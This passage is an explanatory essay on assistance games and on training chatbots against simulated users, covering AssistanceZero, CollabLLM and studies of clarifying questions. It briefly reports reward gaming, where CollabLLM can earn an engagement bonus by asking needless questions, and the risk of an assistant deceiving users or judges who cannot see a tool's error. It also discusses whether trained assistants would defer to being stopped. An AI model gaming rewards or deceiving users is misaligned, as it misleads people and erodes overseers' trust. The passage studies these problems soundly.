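| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others. Nobody had programmed it to do this; the network had learned what breaking a block usually indicates about θ.

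Few experiments on assistance games have tested a trained assistant with real people. In this one, AssistanceZero clearly helped strangers build houses it had never seen. The assistants trained by imitation barely helped, but there are good reasons not to attribute this to imitation in general.

### What the imitators lacked

The second imitator learned to assist from nine games by a single player, far less data than developers use to fine-tune chatbots. Imitation could in principle do better, since a perfect copy of the human expert, who was rated 4.0, would have beaten AssistanceZero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about imitation with plenty of good examples, but it does show how to get more out of a few. Nine recordings were too few to teach a network how to help, whereas 18, together with a known reward and a lot of simulated practice, were enough to produce a model of a human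 player that was useful for training an assistant.

AssistanceZero, the winning method, also uses imitation. It practises with the planning clone, which starts from a network that copies people. Without that network, it would have had to practise with one of the models that build like machines. The first imitator relies on a copy of the same five people, but it uses the copy to decide what to do, while AssistanceZero uses its copy to learn what a person's actions mean and how to fit in with them.

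The comparison also has no RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF usually has one agent, and that raters compare single responses. In this game, more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and nobody can say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. That is a good reason not to collect ratings of single actions, but people could have compared whole stretches of building. Without such a baseline, the results don't show that an assistance game produces better helpers than RLHF.

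The task suits assistance games unusually well. The participants followed a blueprint, so they knew what they wanted and didn't change their minds. A program can use the blueprint to score every action, which isn't possible when the goal is a good holiday or a well-written letter. Both players see the whole building site, and they can undo any mistake by breaking a block. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant can infer a goal and help with it, but not whether it would tell its user about a hidden failure or let someone switch it off. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest an assistance game for chatbots in which language models could play the person and judge the results, but it would lack most of these advantages.

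### Later work

Research since then has mostly tackled parts of the problem. *MindZero* (2026) returns to a small grid, where a helper watches someone put together two blocks of particular colours. The helper must come up with its own guesses about the goal at every step, and it is scored on how much faster the person finishes. It saves little time if it waits too long to help, but it can lose a lot if it helps early with the wrong goal.

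Another aim is to build the human model with less data. Eighteen recorded games is not many, but for most tasks a designer starts with none. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) describes an assistant that makes suggestions to imperfect users. It needs no recordings because a few adjustable numbers describe how users accept suggestions and what they do otherwise. Dieckow and Murena tested it in a toy environment, including cases where those numbers were wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead reduce the computation by stopping after one round of best responses.

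Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* announces the company's open-source Minecraft assistant, the most direct successor to AssistanceZero. It has the same set-up, starts with little more than the game's commands, and trains on a recording of each session with its user. This could replace the simulated person with thousands of real ones. The announcement gives no measurements of how much the assistant helps, and when a player builds freely, there is no blueprint to check the assistant's work against.

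## Assistance games for language models

In the Minecraft game, a program can check every block against the blueprint of the house. A chatbot's users bring no blueprint, and what they want rarely divides into 1,100 separate locations. Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless end their paper with a sketch of an assistance game made of conversations, which they hope could replace RLHF. Language models would play most of the parts:

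| Part of the game | In a conversation |
|---|---|
| Actions | the messages, which the user and the assistant send in turn |
| State | everything they have written so far |
| θ | a written description of a task, which the assistant can't see |
| Human model | a language model with instructions to act as someone who has that task, perhaps after extra training on real chats |
| Reward | the verdict of another language model, the judge, which reads the task description and decides whether the assistant completed the task |

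Developers would pick a task from a large collection, let the two models talk until the simulated user stops, and train the assistant on the resulting reward. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, and the reward could depend on whether the finished program passes them. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant earns more reward by finding bugs the user would have missed.

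Laidlaw and colleagues expect less incentive to deceive than under RLHF, because an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. This works only if the judge can see what happened as well as what the user wanted. In the failed booking that Williams and colleagues studied, a judge shown the user's goal and the chat, but not the booking tool's error message, would be fooled too. Tests are safer because they run the program itself.

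### One request with hidden tests

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two chatbot replies to a user who asks for a function that tokenises a text file, which means splitting the text into words and punctuation marks. The request leaves open whether to keep capital letters, punctuation and common words such as "the". One reply is a complete program that puts everything in lower case and removes the punctuation and common words. The other asks the user about these choices.

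Suppose the hidden tests check all three choices, and the assistant guesses each one correctly 70% of the time. A program that passes is worth 10 points and a question loses 1. All three guesses are right with probability 0.7³, or 34%, so the options are worth:

- writing the program at once: 0.34 × 10 = 3.4
- asking about the three choices, then writing it: 10 − 1 = 9

A method that scores single replies does not count the 9, because the assistant earns it one message later. When the tests are run on the first reply, the program averages 3.4 and the question gets 0 because it contains no code.

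A user who notices a mistake could also ask for a correction. If each round of corrections loses 3 points, writing first is worth about 8.0, so asking is still better. If it loses only 1 point, writing first is worth 9.3, so the assistant should write a draft and let the user respond. In the real example, the simulated user objected to the first program, but the revised version still failed the tests. The program written after the assistant asked its question passed all of them.

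Wu and colleagues scored the two replies in several ways. A language model used to judge helpfulness rated the immediate program higher than the question. Both replies scored zero on the tests alone, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question scored much higher only when the score included the next two or three turns of the conversation.

### Training on simulated conversations

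CollabLLM makes that longer view into a training method. The score for a reply *m* is

MR(*m*) = E[R\*(conversation | *g*)],

where *g* is the user's goal and the average covers different ways the conversation might continue. To estimate it, Wu and colleagues have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, play a user who knows *g*, and simulate a few more turns after each possible reply. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computing time. R\* adds up three things: success at the task, a penalty of at most 1 for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and a rating between 0 and 1 from a language model for how engaging the conversation is.

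They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to prefer replies with higher scores. For comparison, they tested the same model without this training, both as it was and with instructions to ask questions:

| | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a document to the user's target (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
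| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens the model writes per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Interactivity while writing documents (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the better of the two comparison models. For coding, this amounts to two more programs in every hundred. Interactivity rose much more, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded it directly.

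The reward for engagement also makes CollabLLM different from an assistance game. In the kitchen example, a question brought no reward in itself and was worth asking only if the answer might change the drink. CollabLLM can get slightly more reward by asking a question whose answer it doesn't need, as long as the question makes the conversation seem more engaging.

People still found CollabLLM more useful than the alternatives. In a study, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People using it finished 10.4% faster than those using the original model and 15.6% faster than those using the model instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. CollabLLM had a milder form of this problem, and one participant complained of having to repeat information.

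### Learning which question to ask

One way to give a simulated user a goal that the assistant can't see is to start with a complete request and delete parts of it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) does this with long descriptions of images. A language model splits each description into details, weights each detail by importance and writes a yes-or-no check for it. A program then hides some details, choosing important ones more often, and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. The simulated user has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. At the end, the assistant writes its own full description for an image generator, and its reward is the share of the hidden details it recovered.

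Suppose the request is for a picture of a family at breakfast. The hidden details are an oak table, a window on the left and a basket of bread, with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. An assistant that finds out about the table and the bread recovers 1.4 / 2.0, or 70%, of what was missing. (Counting the details equally gives 67%, and in the paper the two ways of counting ranked every evaluation identically.)

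As in the kitchen example, the value of a question is how much its answer is expected to improve the result. The simulated users differ in patience, and the assistant can't predict when one will stop answering, so it has a reason to ask the more valuable questions first, such as the one about the table before the one about the bread.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in this way and tested it in 456 sessions with 76 people who were trying to reproduce a reference picture. People got significantly closer to the picture with the trained model than with the untrained one, while answering fewer questions and spending less time. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. However, the goal was unusually definite because each participant could see the picture.

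Other training methods use separate rewards for the decision to ask and for the question itself. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only instructions to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their first reward measures how much the user's answer raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct solution. If the answer raises it from 10% to 60%, the reward is log 6, and if the answer leaves it at 10%, the reward is zero. The second reward is a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which somebody has to label. In an assistance game, the decision to ask would depend on the stakes, so the assistant might ask about an ambiguity before making a bank transfer but not about the same ambiguity before writing a joke.

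### Goals that users leave out

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot immediately empties the current account, which leads to overdraft fees.

The experiment uses standard planning puzzles instead of bank accounts. A person has several goals but has told the robot only some of them, and is also mistaken about the state of the world. A language model receives the stated goals, the actual state of the world, the state the person believes it is in, and the plan the person expects the robot to follow. It must name all of the person's goals without adding false ones. The plan can help it infer the unstated goals. For example, if the plan includes calibrating a camera for some object, the person may want a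 photograph of it.

None of the models asked a question unless told to. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instructions asked for the person's goals outright, and a model that simply answered was doing as it was told. In a second test, the models had instructions to ask questions first, and another language model that knew the true goals answered for the person. The table shows how often two of the models then named exactly the right goals:

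| Puzzle | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Serving sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Exploring a planet | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Pointing satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped a great deal with the blocks, but elsewhere it often made no difference or did harm. One reason is that the models inferred too much from the answers. In the planet puzzles, the share of Qwen's responses that included goals the person didn't have rose from 5% to 34%. The model playing the person also gave unreliable answers, sometimes stating false facts or calling the list of goals complete when it wasn't. As with the sleepy owner in the kitchen, these errors made questions less valuable.

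Gemma and Qwen are open models with 26 and 27 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about the strongest systems. They do show that a model can ask relevant questions and still end up with a worse estimate of what someone wants.

### Who plays the user

The easiest way to make a simulated user is to tell an existing chatbot to act like one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is good enough in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Their training method is close to that of Laidlaw and colleagues. The judges see a summary of what the user wants, but the assistant has to work it out from the conversation. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. For one simulated user, they fine-tuned a model on real people's messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with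 ChatGPT.

The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one, first on a benchmark of real requests and then in a study with 283 people:

| Simulated user during training | Benchmark | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to act as a user | 55% | 51% |
| Chatbot that continues from a real user's first message | 60% | not tested |
| Chatbot with a personality, such as "impatient" | 61% | not tested |
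| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68% | 58% |

Training against the role-playing chatbot did not measurably improve the assistant's performance with real people. Developers who tested the assistant only on that chatbot would not have discovered this, because its score on that test rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly either, but a larger fine-tuned one raised the benchmark figure from 68% to 75%.

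The fine-tuned user's advantage was greatest in creative writing and editing, and there was no significant difference in maths or coding. A realistic user may therefore matter less in a coding game with hidden tests than in most other games. The human study is limited because participants chose between two replies at every turn, and a choice between single replies tends to favour an immediate answer over a useful question.

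Chatbots are poor at simulating users because developers have trained them to be good assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) points out that people reveal what they want gradually, phrase it oddly and leave when they have had enough, whereas chatbots playing users tend to be clear and cooperative. Better assistants were also worse at playing users. When Naous and colleagues replaced the chatbot playing the user with a model they had trained on real users' messages, the success rate of the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on coding and maths tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

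In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency outside conversation. They collected about 26 million responses by 208,000 people in psychology experiments and measured how well language models predicted them. Post-training, which turns a base model that only predicts text into an assistant, made predictions worse in every model family tested. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Qwen models, even though the base models kept improving. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other characteristics made almost no difference to its predictions about that person.

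Someone who builds a human model by prompting a chatbot therefore starts from the less human-like version, and upgrading to a newer chatbot may make the model worse. This kind of error in the human model changes what the assistant learns to infer.

Suppose that half of the people who ask for the tokenising function need to keep the capitals, and the rest don't care and never mention it. A role-playing user who needs them says so in the first message 90% of the time. A real one does so 30% of the time. When the first message doesn't mention capitals, the chance that the user needs them is:

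- with the role-playing user: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 9%
- with a real user: 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5) = 41%

Suppose the assistant loses 10 points for removing capitals that someone needs and 1 point for asking a question. In training, going ahead without asking loses only 0.9 points on average, so the assistant learns to remove capitals whenever the user hasn't said to keep them. With real users, this policy loses 4.1 points on average, even though it is optimal in the training game.

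Training language models on human data makes them somewhat better at simulating people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from earlier psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better than the original model did, even in new tasks. Naous and colleagues got better simulated users when they started from a base model instead of a finished assistant.

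Recorded conversations also have limits. The WildChat messages that Suh and colleagues used for training date from 2023 and 2024, and people may behave differently with an assistant that asks good questions. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training. They also get each user's goal by having a language model summarise the conversation, so θ omits anything the person wanted but never mentioned, and the judges can't reward the assistant for discovering it. Ellis and colleagues' empowerment training needs neither a simulated user nor a list of goals, but it teaches a coding assistant when to stop writing and doesn't teach it what to ask.

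### What the training actually produces

Rohin Shah, who led the comparison between assistance and reward learning, thinks highly of assistance games as a framework but has mostly moved on to other work. His main objection concerns deep learning. Training a neural network searches through a vast number of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds is the intelligent part. For the safety arguments about assistance games to apply, that program would itself have to be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. But training tests only what the program does on the training examples, and many different programs would behave the same way on those examples.

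Two assistants might both ask about capital letters before tokenising a file, one because it is unsure what the user needs and the other because it has learned that asking a question before a text-processing job usually leads to a good score. If they behave identically in every training conversation, they get the same reward. But they may behave very differently when a user tells them to abandon a job halfway through. The off-switch theorem gives the first assistant a reason to comply, because the instruction is evidence about what the user wants, but it doesn't predict what the second will do.

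Early researchers on assistance games had little reason to dwell on this. Lawrence Chan, whose work on people who are still learning what they like began as a 2017 internship project, recalls that the most impressive systems then were game-players such as AlphaGo, which could not predict human preferences. Researchers usually solved small assistance games with programs that kept an explicit belief about θ. Chan's project needed a belief about the person's own beliefs, which was too large to write down, so Chan trained a neural network and let it keep track of whatever it needed. This approach was new at the time but has since become normal. According to Chan, most researchers treated any gap between the training reward and what a system went on to pursue as a lack of capability, which would matter less as systems improved.

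By 2022, the field had settled on RLHF. Chan calls it a much cruder version of assistance games, one that has no person acting alongside the machine and doesn't account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models, and that researchers learned too little from them to justify the effort. Researchers working on simulated users have since restored a user who takes part in the conversation, though few of these projects use the mathematics of assistance games beyond the hidden goal.

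Shah's objection applies to every way of training a neural network, including RLHF, so it is no reason to prefer a worse objective. When people rate single replies, a program scores worse for asking a question, whatever its reason. In an assistance game, an assistant that is uncertain about the person's goals is at least among the programs that score well. Shah accepts much of this. He separates the question of what an AI system should do, which assistance games address, from the question of how to make it do that, and he agrees that deep learning can be used to solve assistance games. He works on the second question because he finds it more pressing.

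Engineers can also build part of the uncertainty into the system. AssistanceZero's goal head, for example, produces readable predictions of what the house will look like. This answers the objection only partly, because the trained assistant did just as well with the search turned off, when its policy head chose actions without using those predictions. The predictions engineers can read may therefore not be what guides a system's actions. Nobody has yet shown how to build a similar goal head for tasks that people describe in words.

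The remaining option is to test the finished program in situations unlike its training. Wu and colleagues took a version of CollabLLM trained only on coding conversations and gave it questions, some of them ambiguous, about short passages of text. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10%. The larger rise on the ambiguous questions suggests that the model had learned something general about when it lacks information. The rise on the clear ones suggests that it had also become more likely to ask whether or not it needed to. Engineers could test deference similarly, by training a model without examples of users withdrawing or reversing a request mid-task and then having users do so.
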